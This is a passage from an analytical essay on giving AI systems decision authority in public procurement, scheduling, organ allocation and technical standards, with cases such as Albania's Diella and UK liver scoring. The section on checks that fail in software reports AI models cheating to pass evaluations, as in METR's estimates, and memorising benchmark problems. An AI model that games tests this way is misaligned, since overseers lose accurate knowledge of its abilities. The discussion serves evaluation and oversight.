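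In Hart and colleagues' model, contractors are always cheaper than public employees. Their quality may be lower, but it may also be higher because they have more reason to invent improvements that they can sell to the government. Public provision is better when lost quality cancels most of the savings and either improvements matter little or employees have enough reason to pursue them.

Hart and colleagues assume that the quality lost to a cost cut is never worth more than the money saved. They acknowledge that real cuts could do more harm than this, and give untrained guards as an example. The school roof does not fit the assumption either, because the council saves €10,000 on the price but pays €18,000 more for repairs.

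### What carries over to an AI system

Both theories describe people who respond to money. Some of their assumptions hold for an AI buyer and others need replacing.

| Assumption | Does it hold for an AI with decision authority? |
|---|---|
| One choice affects a scored result and an unscored one | Yes |
| The worker has limited effort to divide | Mostly no: software can read every page of both bids, and the trade-off lies in the bids |
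| Rewards work through pay, and financial risk makes them less attractive | No for the AI, yes for the company that supplies it |
| A fixed wage produces willing and balanced work | No clear equivalent |
| Nobody can describe quality fully in advance | Yes, since someone has to write the AI's objective |
| Whoever has control can lower quality without permission | Yes |
| Lost quality never exceeds the saving | Unsafe |

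The lack of an equivalent to a fixed wage is a serious difficulty. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to stop rewarding the measured task and rely on the worker's willingness to follow instructions. A traffic-signal scheduler cannot work that way, because it needs a quantity to minimise. A language model could take an instruction to choose the best bid overall and might follow it well, but its authority would then rest on something other than a score. Under the proposal, people would grant authority based on measured results, and multitask theory predicts that relying heavily on those results will damage whatever they leave out.

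The theories apply fully to the people around the AI. If the council bases renewal of the supplier's contract on recorded savings, the supplier's engineers have reason to tune the system towards low prices. Builders will respond too. The firm that made bid B lost because it offered a better roof, so next time it may offer a worse one for €90,000, leaving the AI to choose between two roofs that leak.

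An AI is easier to correct than a contractor in one respect. A council that owns its software can change the objective as soon as the first roof leaks, without going to court or negotiating. The council loses this advantage if the supplier owns the software and the contract fixes the objective for years.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents through the state's online services platform. Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and that they would be "100 per cent" free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details about human oversight.

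Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to it, only tasks such as processing data and returning quick answers. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Albania would not delegate procurement exclusively to the system. If officials make the final choice, Diella has no decision authority.

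The documented record concerns Diella's work as an assistant. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported on a video message in Diella's name, released when the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing in November 2026. The message claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents issued, and described procurement as a future task. These totals show heavy use, but not how many of the documents were correct or whether Diella can choose a builder. None of these reports names a tender that Diella has awarded.

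Most of what officials said that month was about the future. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reported that under the new model AI would analyse risks and prepare paperwork, and Diella would hold a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer had to collect documents. Work on the system was only beginning. On 17 November Rama announced a second AI, Gjoni, which Kokonozi (2026) also described as coming soon in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, a report for the public broadcaster. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported Rama as saying that Gjoni would focus on a range of procurement processes and that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. In the same month 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026) reported that he was aiming for procurement run entirely by AI.

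The timetable is unclear. In October, the economy minister said procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026), a government notice dated without a day or month, gives her target as autumn "of next year". As of mid-November 2026, Diella had a ministerial title and a record of issuing documents, but no documented record of making purchases.

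Rama did offer one figure that outsiders could check if they had the procurement records and the starting year. He claimed that procedures without competition had fallen by 92.3 per cent, according to Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). However, he did not credit Diella with the fall in that claim, and the number of competitive procedures is a proxy for honest buying, since two companies with the same owner can both submit bids.

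If Diella begins to award contracts, outsiders could compare prices with official estimates, count bidders and upheld complaints, and later add up the repairs. They could not confirm that tenders were entirely free of corruption, because investigators find corruption only where they look. This is another instance of the selective-labels problem. A fall in detected cases might mean that officials had become more honest or better at hiding corruption.

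Corruption can also happen before an AI sees any bids. El País reports that Albanian prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest. The allegations range from tender rigging to kidnapping and intimidating a businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. None of them concern a decision by Diella. But even an AI that scored bids perfectly would miss the alleged intimidation, because it can't score a bid that a competitor was scared out of making. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the AI minister made a mistake or made fraud easier, and suggested it might be the programmer.

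Corruption is a related risk. In Hart and colleagues' model, a politician can extract a larger bribe by selling control of a prison than by appointing its warden, because that control lasts, whereas a warden can be dismissed before he earns anything. Control over an AI buyer would be valuable for the same reason. Whoever writes its criteria could favour one company in every tender, even if the AI then scored the bids honestly.

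### Checks that fail in software

These problems seem likely to be smaller in software, where a programmer can run a test in seconds, repeat it easily and get a clear pass or fail. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, an AI receives a description of a fault in a real program and writes a repair. The repair counts as successful if it passes automated tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI examined 138 problems that AI models often failed, or 27.6 per cent of the set. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). The rate in the unaudited problems may be much lower, since OpenAI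 had picked out the ones most likely to be faulty.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower the score by marking good work as wrong, while familiar problems raise it by letting a model repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell how much each fault changed it. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of the same kind, in 2026. An institution that relies on automated tests therefore needs to budget for people to check them.

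A system can also pass a sound test by cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

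The gap can be this wide because the time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length, solves 45 honestly, cheats to pass 20 and fails 35. Counting the cheated runs as failures gives a success rate of 45 per cent, so the horizon must be shorter than these tasks. Counting them as successes gives 65 per cent, so the horizon must be longer, and evaluators have to look for it among harder tasks, where they may have little data.

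Unlike METR, a council that reads only the summary score would not know that the model had cheated. It therefore needs access to the records of how the AI reached the result, and it should decide in advance how to treat a result that meets the criterion by forbidden means. When deciding whether to widen an AI's authority, the council should also consider whether a system that learns to cheat on one task will cheat on others.

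### Remedies and their costs

The council could score the AI on repairs, delays and complaints from the school as well as price. This would have revealed the problem with bid A, but only if the council counted repairs for long enough. If it counted only first-year repairs and the roof began to leak in the third year, the measure would miss the leak. Collecting data for each added measure also costs money, and somebody has to decide how many days of delay are worth €1,000. Under the multitask model, whatever the council still leaves out could suffer more than before.

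A contract can sometimes make the price reflect a quality it would otherwise miss. If the council required every bidder to pay for ten years of repairs, bidder A would have to charge about €110,000 to cover its costs, compared with €102,000 for B, and an AI that compared only prices would choose correctly. But builders will charge for the risk, some small firms won't be able to bear it, and a guarantee is worthless if the firm closes.

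Delayed audits catch faults that take time to appear. The council could inspect each roof after five years and revise the AI's score. But an AI that awards 200 contracts a year will have awarded 1,000 before the first result arrives. By then the council may have changed the software twice, and the results would then apply to a system it no longer uses. Checks after one and two years would give earlier warning but catch fewer faults.

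Random inspection is quicker. If one new roof in twenty has a hidden defect, engineers who open up 30 roofs have a 79 per cent chance of finding one, and with 60 roofs the chance is 95 per cent. Sixty inspections at €1,000 each cost €60,000, which the council recovers if the findings prevent eight losses of €8,000. The engineers must choose the roofs at random after the work is finished, so that neither the supplier nor the builders can prepare. Where builders might bribe an inspector, a second inspector has to repeat part of the work, which raises the cost.

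Officials could test the AI directly by adding hidden checks, which are invented tenders for which they already know the best answer. One might include a very low bid from a fictitious builder whose earlier roofs all leaked. Secret cases are harder to game, but bidders have a fair claim to know the rules by which they win or lose, so the council can publish the criterion and hide only the test cases. Officials also need to keep writing new cases, because once the old ones appear in training data, as some of the SWE-bench problems did, a good score may reflect memory. Someone else must check that the officials' supposed best answers are right.

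## Value judgments inside scheduling and allocation

Even a council that scored its AI on every later repair would have to decide how many days of delay are worth €1,000. Scheduling and allocation problems involve many such choices. People overlook them because the software produces one best answer, which may be correct for the problem as the designers defined it.

### A power cut in two districts

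Suppose a storm cuts power to two districts and the electricity company has one repair crew. District A has 900 homes and needs three hours' work. District B has 100 homes and needs one hour. If the crew starts with A, its homes wait three hours and B's wait four, for a total of 900 × 3 + 100 × 4 = 3,100 home-hours without power. If the crew starts with B, the total is 100 × 1 + 900 × 4 = 3,700. An AI that minimises home-hours will therefore send the crew to A first.

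If the company asks for the shortest average wait per district, the AI will choose B first. The average is 2.5 hours if B goes first (waits of one and four hours) and 3.5 hours if A does (three and four hours). The home-hours total counts every home equally, while this average counts every district equally. Counting districts equally seems odd for electricity, but it would seem natural if A and B were two universities sharing a telescope.

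Suppose ten of B's homes depend on medical equipment, and the company counts each of them as w ordinary homes. Starting with A gives 2,700 + 4 × (90 + 10w), or 3,060 + 40w. Starting with B gives (90 + 10w) + 3,600, or 3,690 + 10w. The second total is smaller when 30w is more than 630, so B should go first if each medical home counts for more than 21 ordinary homes.

The company can measure everything in this example except w, though evidence helps in setting it. If the equipment's batteries last eight hours, a four-hour wait may do little harm, but if they last two, somebody could die. Even a doctor who knew the exact risk of death, however, could not deduce from it how many ordinary homes should stay dark to prevent that death.

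People can find the value judgments in a problem like this by checking its objective, weights, constraints and time horizon, and who is counted. Each row of the table after the first makes one change to the original instruction, and each change sends the crew to B.

| Part of the problem | Instruction | A first | B first | Crew starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Minimise home-hours without power | 3,100 | 3,700 | A |
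| Objective | Minimise the average wait per district | 3.5 hours | 2.5 hours | B |
| Weights | Count each medical home as 30 homes | 4,260 | 3,990 | B |
| Constraints | Medical homes must have power within two hours | Not allowed | Allowed | B |
| Time horizon | Count only the first three hours | 3,000 | 2,800 | B |
| Who is counted | Leave out 700 empty holiday homes in A | 1,000 | 900 | B |

A constraint works like an unlimited weight, since no number of ordinary homes can outweigh the ten medical ones. The time horizon is the easiest part to mistake for a technical detail. With a three-hour horizon, starting with A appears to help nobody, because A's 900 homes get their power back just as the count stops. An analyst might pick three hours only because the company's fault log covers that long, and the crew would then go to the wrong district by the company's own standard.

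### School buses and start times in Boston

In the winter of 2016, Boston's public schools launched a national competition for a better way to plan bus routes and school start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's algorithm, which assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. In the summer of 2017 the district used the algorithm to cut its fleet by 7 per cent. The researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, put the saving at about $5 million a year.

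Bus routing involves value judgments, because someone has to decide how far a six-year-old may walk to her stop and how long she may ride. But a district can keep its existing limits and look for a plan that needs fewer buses, and such a plan makes few families worse off.

Start times are harder. A bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. If three schools need ten buses each and all start at 8.30, the district needs thirty buses. If they start at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30, ten may be enough, but one school has to start at 7.30. Boston also wanted later starts for teenagers, who lose sleep when school starts early. The team therefore searched for timetables that balanced transport costs against such goals.

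The resulting plan moved many high schools later and many elementary schools earlier. Boston's school committee approved the reform in December 2017. Parents of younger children then protested that early starts and early afternoon finishes would disrupt their work and childcare, and the district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month. It kept the bus routing. K-12 Dive, a trade publication, reports that the MIT team continued to work with the district on transport.

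Bertsimas later told an interviewer, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." This is only partly right, because a mother who would have to leave work in the early afternoon may understand the big picture and still think the plan gives too little weight to the burden on her family.

The same researchers produced both plans, and the immediate results were equally easy to check. Anyone could count the buses or look up a school's start time. The routing plan survived because families broadly agreed on what counted as an improvement.

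### Who gets the next liver

In the UK, a score determines who is first offered about half of all livers from deceased donors. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, then introduced a national scheme. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it gives the scheme's two expected results as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

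The designers had to choose between three goals for allocating livers, which the charity British Liver Trust sets out for patients. They could give each liver to the sickest patient, who has the least time to wait. They could give it to the person likely to live longest afterwards, to get the most use from the organ. Or they could give it to the person who would gain the most extra life from a transplant. They chose the third goal, which combines the other two but is the hardest for doctors to check.

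NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival, in days, after receiving the particular liver, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Survival beyond five years does not count, so nobody can score more than about 1,826.

Modelling based on patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023 shows how this limit affects people of different ages. Older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease, but the score's formulas gave them very different prospects.

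| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Benefit score | 1,317 days | 706 days |

The two groups have almost the same survival after a transplant because most patients live close to the full five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score therefore depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. They find this ironic, because the promise to account for survival after the operation was the main reason for replacing the old system.

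Counting survival over a longer period can change who gets a liver. In a hypothetical case, a woman of 30 would live two years without a transplant and 25 years with one, while a man of 65 would live six months without one and 12 years with one. If only the first five years count, he gets the liver because he gains four and a half years and she gains three. Counting their whole lives would give it to her instead, since she gains 23 years and he gains eleven and a half.

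The lifetime horizon is also a value judgment, and there is a good case for giving the man the liver. Without it he will die in six months, while she has two years in which another liver may arrive, and if one does, both live. The case is weaker if a new older patient ranks above her each time a liver arrives. Waiting also does harm that a survival score leaves out. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, a patient who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work by the second year.

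The scheme's developers seem to have picked five years because that was how much follow-up data they had. In 2015, well before the launch, a patient group warned them through official channels that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be. They also point out that public explanations of the score focused on its inputs, such as age and blood tests, although the quantity it predicts often matters more for fairness.

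In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had discovered the score by accident, then learned that her doctors could not override it and that she had no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. TechInformed, citing a BBC report, made the less absolute claim that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

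NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove the claim that no young patient could get a liver through the score, but not the complaint that young patients had to be much sicker than older ones to get the same priority. To test that complaint, the service would have to compare equally ill patients of different ages.

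The service could also cite a short-term fall in deaths on the waiting list. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one before it, though they suspect some of the gain came from sharing livers nationally, which happened at the same time. The scheme could therefore meet one of its two stated aims and still have a serious problem with age.

A second fault in the score was a modelling error. The formulas predicted that, other things being equal, patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without it, and for most of the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. Critics could check the prediction against what doctors knew about cancer, and a 2022 revision set out to correct it. A similar check could not show that five years is the wrong horizon, because people may want the formula to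 count the sixth year even if it predicts five-year survival accurately.

In April 2025 the seven patient groups asked a review of the scheme to look beyond five years, reconsider how age affects the score, include quality of life and explain the calculation openly. In a response from September 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS* describes draft recommendations from the review that included much of what the groups wanted. They proposed a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and a right of appeal. The calculation would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable.

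"Need" will require its own definition. The Edinburgh patients in the two age groups had equal need if the word means the severity of liver disease. If it means the risk of dying soon, the older patients had greater need, and the new score could reproduce much of the old pattern.

None of this changed the score immediately. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025, lists two changes, to the number of livers accepted at a time and to the rules for splitting livers. At the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that its implementation would be led by Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who had co-written some of the published criticism of the score.

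### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

The liver score ranks patients by predicted benefit. Other institutions allocate help or burdens by predicted risk, and they may have to choose between groups even when the predictions are sound. Suppose an electricity company uses a risk score to decide which customers must have prepayment meters. Without the meters, 500 of 1,000 customers in one district and 200 of 1,000 in another would fail to pay their bills.

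In both districts, the score's precision (positive predictive value, or PPV) and recall (true-positive rate, or TPR) are each 80 per cent.

In the first district, the score correctly flags 400 of the 500 non-payers. Those 400 make up 80 per cent of its flags, so the other 100 flags are wrong. The company therefore puts meters in the homes of 100 of the 500 reliable payers, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. In the second district, the score correctly flags 160 non-payers and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 reliable payers, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

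The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed this relationship as an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The base rate, p, is the share of customers who would fail to pay. Correct flags make up p × TPR of all customers, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these gives the wrong flags as a share of all customers, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share of reliable payers, gives the false positive rate.

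Better prediction reduces the harm but leaves the ratio between the two districts' false-positive rates unchanged. If PPV and TPR both rise to 95 per cent, the false-positive rates fall to 5 and 1.25 per cent, and a reliable payer in the first district is still four times as likely to get a meter as one in the second. The ratio comes from p/(1 − p), which is 1 in the first district and ¼ in the second. As long as the base rates differ and the score is imperfect, the company cannot equalise all three quantities and has to choose which one to leave unequal.

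| What the company keeps equal | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 5% |
| Precision and false positives | 80% and 80% | 20% and 80% | 5% and 5% |
| Recall and false positives | 80% and 50% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |

In the second row, the company protects reliable payers in the first district but catches only 100 of the 500 non-payers there. In the third row, it equalizes the false-positive rates by giving meters to another 120 reliable payers in the second district. This helps nobody in the first district and leaves half of the flags in the second district wrong.

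Some people would keep the first row because they think a flag should mean the same thing wherever a customer lives, and that the unequal false-positive rates only reflect an unequal number of unpaid bills. A woman in the first district who always pays can object that she runs four times the risk of a meter, although she did nothing to raise her neighbours' arrears. Both sides can accept every figure in the table and still disagree. An AI can calculate the rows, but somebody has to choose one. A company that doesn't know the identity may choose by accident when it tells a supplier to make the score "equally accurate".

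### Letting elected people set the weights

Supporters of the proposal can reply to all these examples that elected officials could set the weights and let the AI solve the resulting problem, a split like the one Blinder proposed for tax policy. People would then make the value judgments before the AI exercised its decision authority.

Setting value weights in advance can work well for power repairs. Before the storm season, the council could decide that a home with medical equipment counts as 30 ordinary homes, and publish the figure. Councillors could defend it to voters in a sentence. They would also choose it without knowing which districts the next storm would hit, so they would have little opportunity to favour their own. The AI would still have to choose the order of repairs, and ten damaged districts can be repaired in 3,628,800 different orders, even with only one crew and no blocked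 roads.

Organ allocation in the United States is moving toward a method in which officials choose factors such as urgency and predicted survival, give each one a weight, and rank patients by the result, according to an article on the BMJ's blog site. The article describes one advantage of algorithms as making people state their values and how much each should count. A crew chief restoring power who had always driven first to the district with the most ventilators might never have had to say how many other homes it was worth delaying to do so.

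Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as an AI system requires. Experienced staff can use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions, but an automated system has no equivalent. The people who build the system fill many of these gaps before it runs. The liver score's five-year horizon seems to have come about this way, and the policy behind the score came from an unelected advisory group.

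The reply is harder to defend when people cannot state a weight until they have seen its results. Suppose the council counts each medical home as 20 ordinary homes and considers this generous. After the storm, starting with A gives a total of 3,860 and starting with B gives 3,890. The AI sends the crew to A because its total is less than 1 per cent lower, and ten people on medical equipment wait four hours. The councillors are appalled, and realise that they never wanted to trade those ten homes against ordinary ones at all and should have asked for a two-hour limit. The AI made no mistake, and no test of its solution would have revealed the problem.

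Something similar happened with Boston's school start times. Cheaper buses and later mornings for teenagers were popular aims, and the school committee had approved the reform. But most parents could judge the trade-off between them only when they saw the start time assigned to their child's school. A survey beforehand might have asked how much they valued sleep or savings, but few people know how much public money a 7.30 start for a six-year-old would have to save to be justified.

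The UK transplant service has also revised a rule for allocating hearts after people saw its effects. Under the old rule, which took no sophisticated algorithm to write, children stood behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the service gave children much higher priority, after doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times as long as adults.

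Supporters can answer that people should see the results before launch. A council could apply its weights to the last fifty storms and see who would have waited. This would probably have exposed the two-hour problem, but such a test can miss problems if nobody looks for the right thing. Allen and colleagues describe simulations that compared the liver score with scores based on need alone and on survival after transplant alone. Narayanan and colleagues say that, in retrospect, simulations run before the launch contained clear signs that the score would do poorly at its stated objectives. The people who commission a simulation should therefore ask for results by age, district and any other group that might lose out, and the people who set the weights should see them.

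People can choose weights by looking at results and still agree on the criterion before the AI starts, as long as they use different cases from the ones the AI will decide. Councillors can adjust the weights using past storms, preferably with district names removed, and settle them before the next storm. They can review the results after a year and apply any changes only to future storms.

This separation is impossible for a one-off decision. Boston had only one timetable to choose, and every family knew which school its child attended, so anyone who adjusted the weights after seeing the timetable would have been choosing which families got the early start. The committee could reasonably have used the software to produce five timetables, listed the cost and the hardest-hit schools for each, and then picked one in public. The committee would then have kept the decision authority and used the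 software only for advice.

Careful public involvement also takes time. Narayanan and colleagues cite a US kidney-matching algorithm that patients and the public helped design. The process took ten years, and a far worse system stayed in use throughout. Revision can also be slow. In 2025, PSC Support complained that changes to the liver scheme, which its own advisers had agreed, had waited more than five years for implementation, and asked for IT systems that could handle them. Elected people who are to correct their weights after seeing the results need software that staff can change before the next few hundred patients go through it.

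## Value judgments inside technical standards

The proposal's two typical uses for AI decision authority are scheduling and setting technical standards. The case for letting AI set standards is strongest when the standard is purely for coordination, meaning that people need to make the same choice but care little which one it is. Suppose a country's electric cars use two charging plugs that work equally well. Drivers would benefit from standardizing on either plug, and anyone could check afterwards that every car fitted every charger.

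The choice is harder once people have bought equipment. If 800 charging stations have plug X, 200 have plug Y and converting a station costs €3,000, choosing X costs the owners of Y stations €600,000, while choosing Y costs the owners of X stations €2.4 million. An AI that minimises conversion costs will choose X. Someone still has to decide whether the owners of Y stations should pay the whole bill or share it with the drivers who benefit.

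Suppose a company holds a patent on X and charges €5 for each new car. If drivers buy 100,000 cars a year, the royalties come to €500,000 a year and exceed the €1.8 million saved on conversions in less than four years. Drivers would then have been better off with Y. But a royalty only moves money from drivers to the company, so an AI told to minimise the country's total costs would ignore it and still choose X. Switching to Y by then would cost €3 million, because all 1,000 stations would have to be converted.

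Officials can settle these disputes before the AI chooses, by fixing compensation and requiring the company to license its patent for free. The remaining choice is close to pure coordination, and AI authority over it is easy to defend. But the AI may add little, since a coin toss could choose between two equally good plugs. It would be more useful in a larger problem, such as assigning radio channels to 500 transmitters so that none interferes with its neighbours.

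### Safety limits

People care a great deal which number drafters choose for a safety standard. Suppose an AI drafts a limit for a toxic metal in toy paint. In animal studies, the largest harmless dose was 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. The AI divides this by 100 in case children are more sensitive, which allows a 10 kg child to swallow 0.05 mg a day. If the child swallows 100 mg of paint a day, each kilogram of paint can contain at most 500 mg of the metal.

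That limit depends on four choices that another drafter could have made differently. A safety margin of 10 instead of 100 would raise the limit to 5,000 mg. Protecting children of 20 kg instead of 10 kg would double it, but leave smaller children less protected. If a laboratory counts only the metal that dissolves in weak acid, and a fifth of it dissolves, paint can contain five times as much metal and still pass. If nobody has measured how much paint children swallow, the AI needs a default value, and assuming 20 mg a day would also raise the limit fivefold. A drafter might defend any of these changes separately, but together they would raise the limit 500-fold and allow paint that is a quarter metal by weight.

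Research can improve some of these choices, for example by measuring how much paint children swallow. But no study can determine how much more parents should pay for toys to give the smallest children extra protection. As with the pollutant limit, health effects appear slowly and are hard to attribute. An AI with authority over the paint limit could therefore build a long record on compliance, which an inspector can measure within a day, but almost none on children's health.

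### Inductive risk and the threshold for action

Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the chance of being wrong when someone accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that this risk brings values into science itself. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would need much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

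Rudner's opponents accepted that scientists make value judgments when they choose what to study, but regarded those choices as coming before science. Rudner's argument is harder to set aside because it concerns accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of the scientific method. Statistical conventions do not remove the choice, since a scientist who tests at the 5 per cent level has still decided to tolerate a certain risk of error. The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000. In a later book, which *Inductive Risk* quotes, she holds that social values belong in ideal scientific reasoning and are not just something scientists fail to keep out.

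A short calculation shows how the costs of error determine the evidence required. Let p be the probability that a product is harmful. Let C_fp be the cost of a false alarm, which means restricting a harmless product, and C_fn the cost of a missed hazard, which means allowing a harmful one. Both costs are the extra loss compared with making the right decision. Restricting the product then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Restriction is the better choice when

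p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp/(C_fp + C_fn).

If a missed hazard and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for restricting a product is a 50 per cent chance that it is harmful. If a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. So if two regulators agree that a product has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, the one using the first threshold will allow it and the one using the second will restrict it.

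The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose an unnecessary restriction would cost a manufacturer €1 million, while a missed hazard would cost the manufacturer €1 million and families €8 million. The threshold is 50 per cent if only the manufacturer's losses count and 10 per cent if everyone's do. A committee made up mostly of manufacturers could settle on too high a threshold without anyone acting dishonestly.

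The rule assumes that the regulator has only two options and can measure both errors in the same unit. It also needs a probability, which may be impossible to justify for a new material. Without one, a regulator could use the minimax rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. In this example, minimax would restrict the product whenever a missed hazard was worse than a false alarm, even if the chance of harm were one in a million. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers minimax too cautious as a general policy, though sometimes wise, and admits he has no account of when to use it.

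### Leaving the threshold to others

Jeffrey agrees with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concludes that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch has a 5 per cent chance of containing live virus, and the doctor would tolerate a 0.1 per cent chance and the vet 10 per cent. Declaring the batch safe would endanger the children, while declaring it unsafe would deprive the monkeys of a vaccine that the vet would have used. If the scientist reports the 5 per cent chance instead, the doctor can reject the batch and the vet can use it.

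Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent, he argues, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and has again decided that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. But he concedes that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice and looks little like ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without probabilities. He allows that his own account may fail because of these problems, but does not think that would vindicate Rudner's.

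Rudner's objection is more persuasive when it concerns the choices made in estimating a probability of harm. Someone must first choose which studies to include and how to extrapolate from high doses in rats to low doses in children. If the threshold is 10 per cent, and one reasonable method gives 6 per cent and another gives 14, the choice of method decides whether the estimate exceeds the threshold. An analyst can report both figures and leave the choice to the regulator, but this soon becomes impractical because ten such choices with two options each can produce 1,024 different results.

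Jeffrey's division of labour still suits an AI with a track record. If about one in ten of the products that an AI rates as 10 per cent likely to be harmful turn out to be harmful, people have evidence that its estimates are sound, at least where harm shows up quickly. But no outcome could show that 10 per cent was the right threshold. The same is true of the risk thresholds for AI developers that Caputo suggests an AI might work out.

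But a standard has to specify which toys pass, so somebody must turn probabilities into a limit. An AI following Jeffrey's principles could draft several limits, estimate the illness and the price of toys under each, and leave the choice to a committee. If Rudner is right, the committee should also ask how the AI made its estimates and in which direction they are likely to be wrong.

### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

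The European Union has handed many choices of this kind to human experts. Its AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

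Once the Commission has approved a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers. If they disagree, they bear the burden of proof. This "presumption of conformity" is a default that distributes risk, because it protects companies from false alarms and makes it harder for authorities to act on a suspected hazard.

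Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that the real rule-making will probably happen in standardisation. Companies may interpret the law themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer. Consumer groups have few resources for the technical meetings, most affected communities have no experience of them, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. They also see a constitutional risk, because even safety standards involve value judgments about acceptable risk. If courts decide that private bodies are making public rules, they may find the delegation unlawful.

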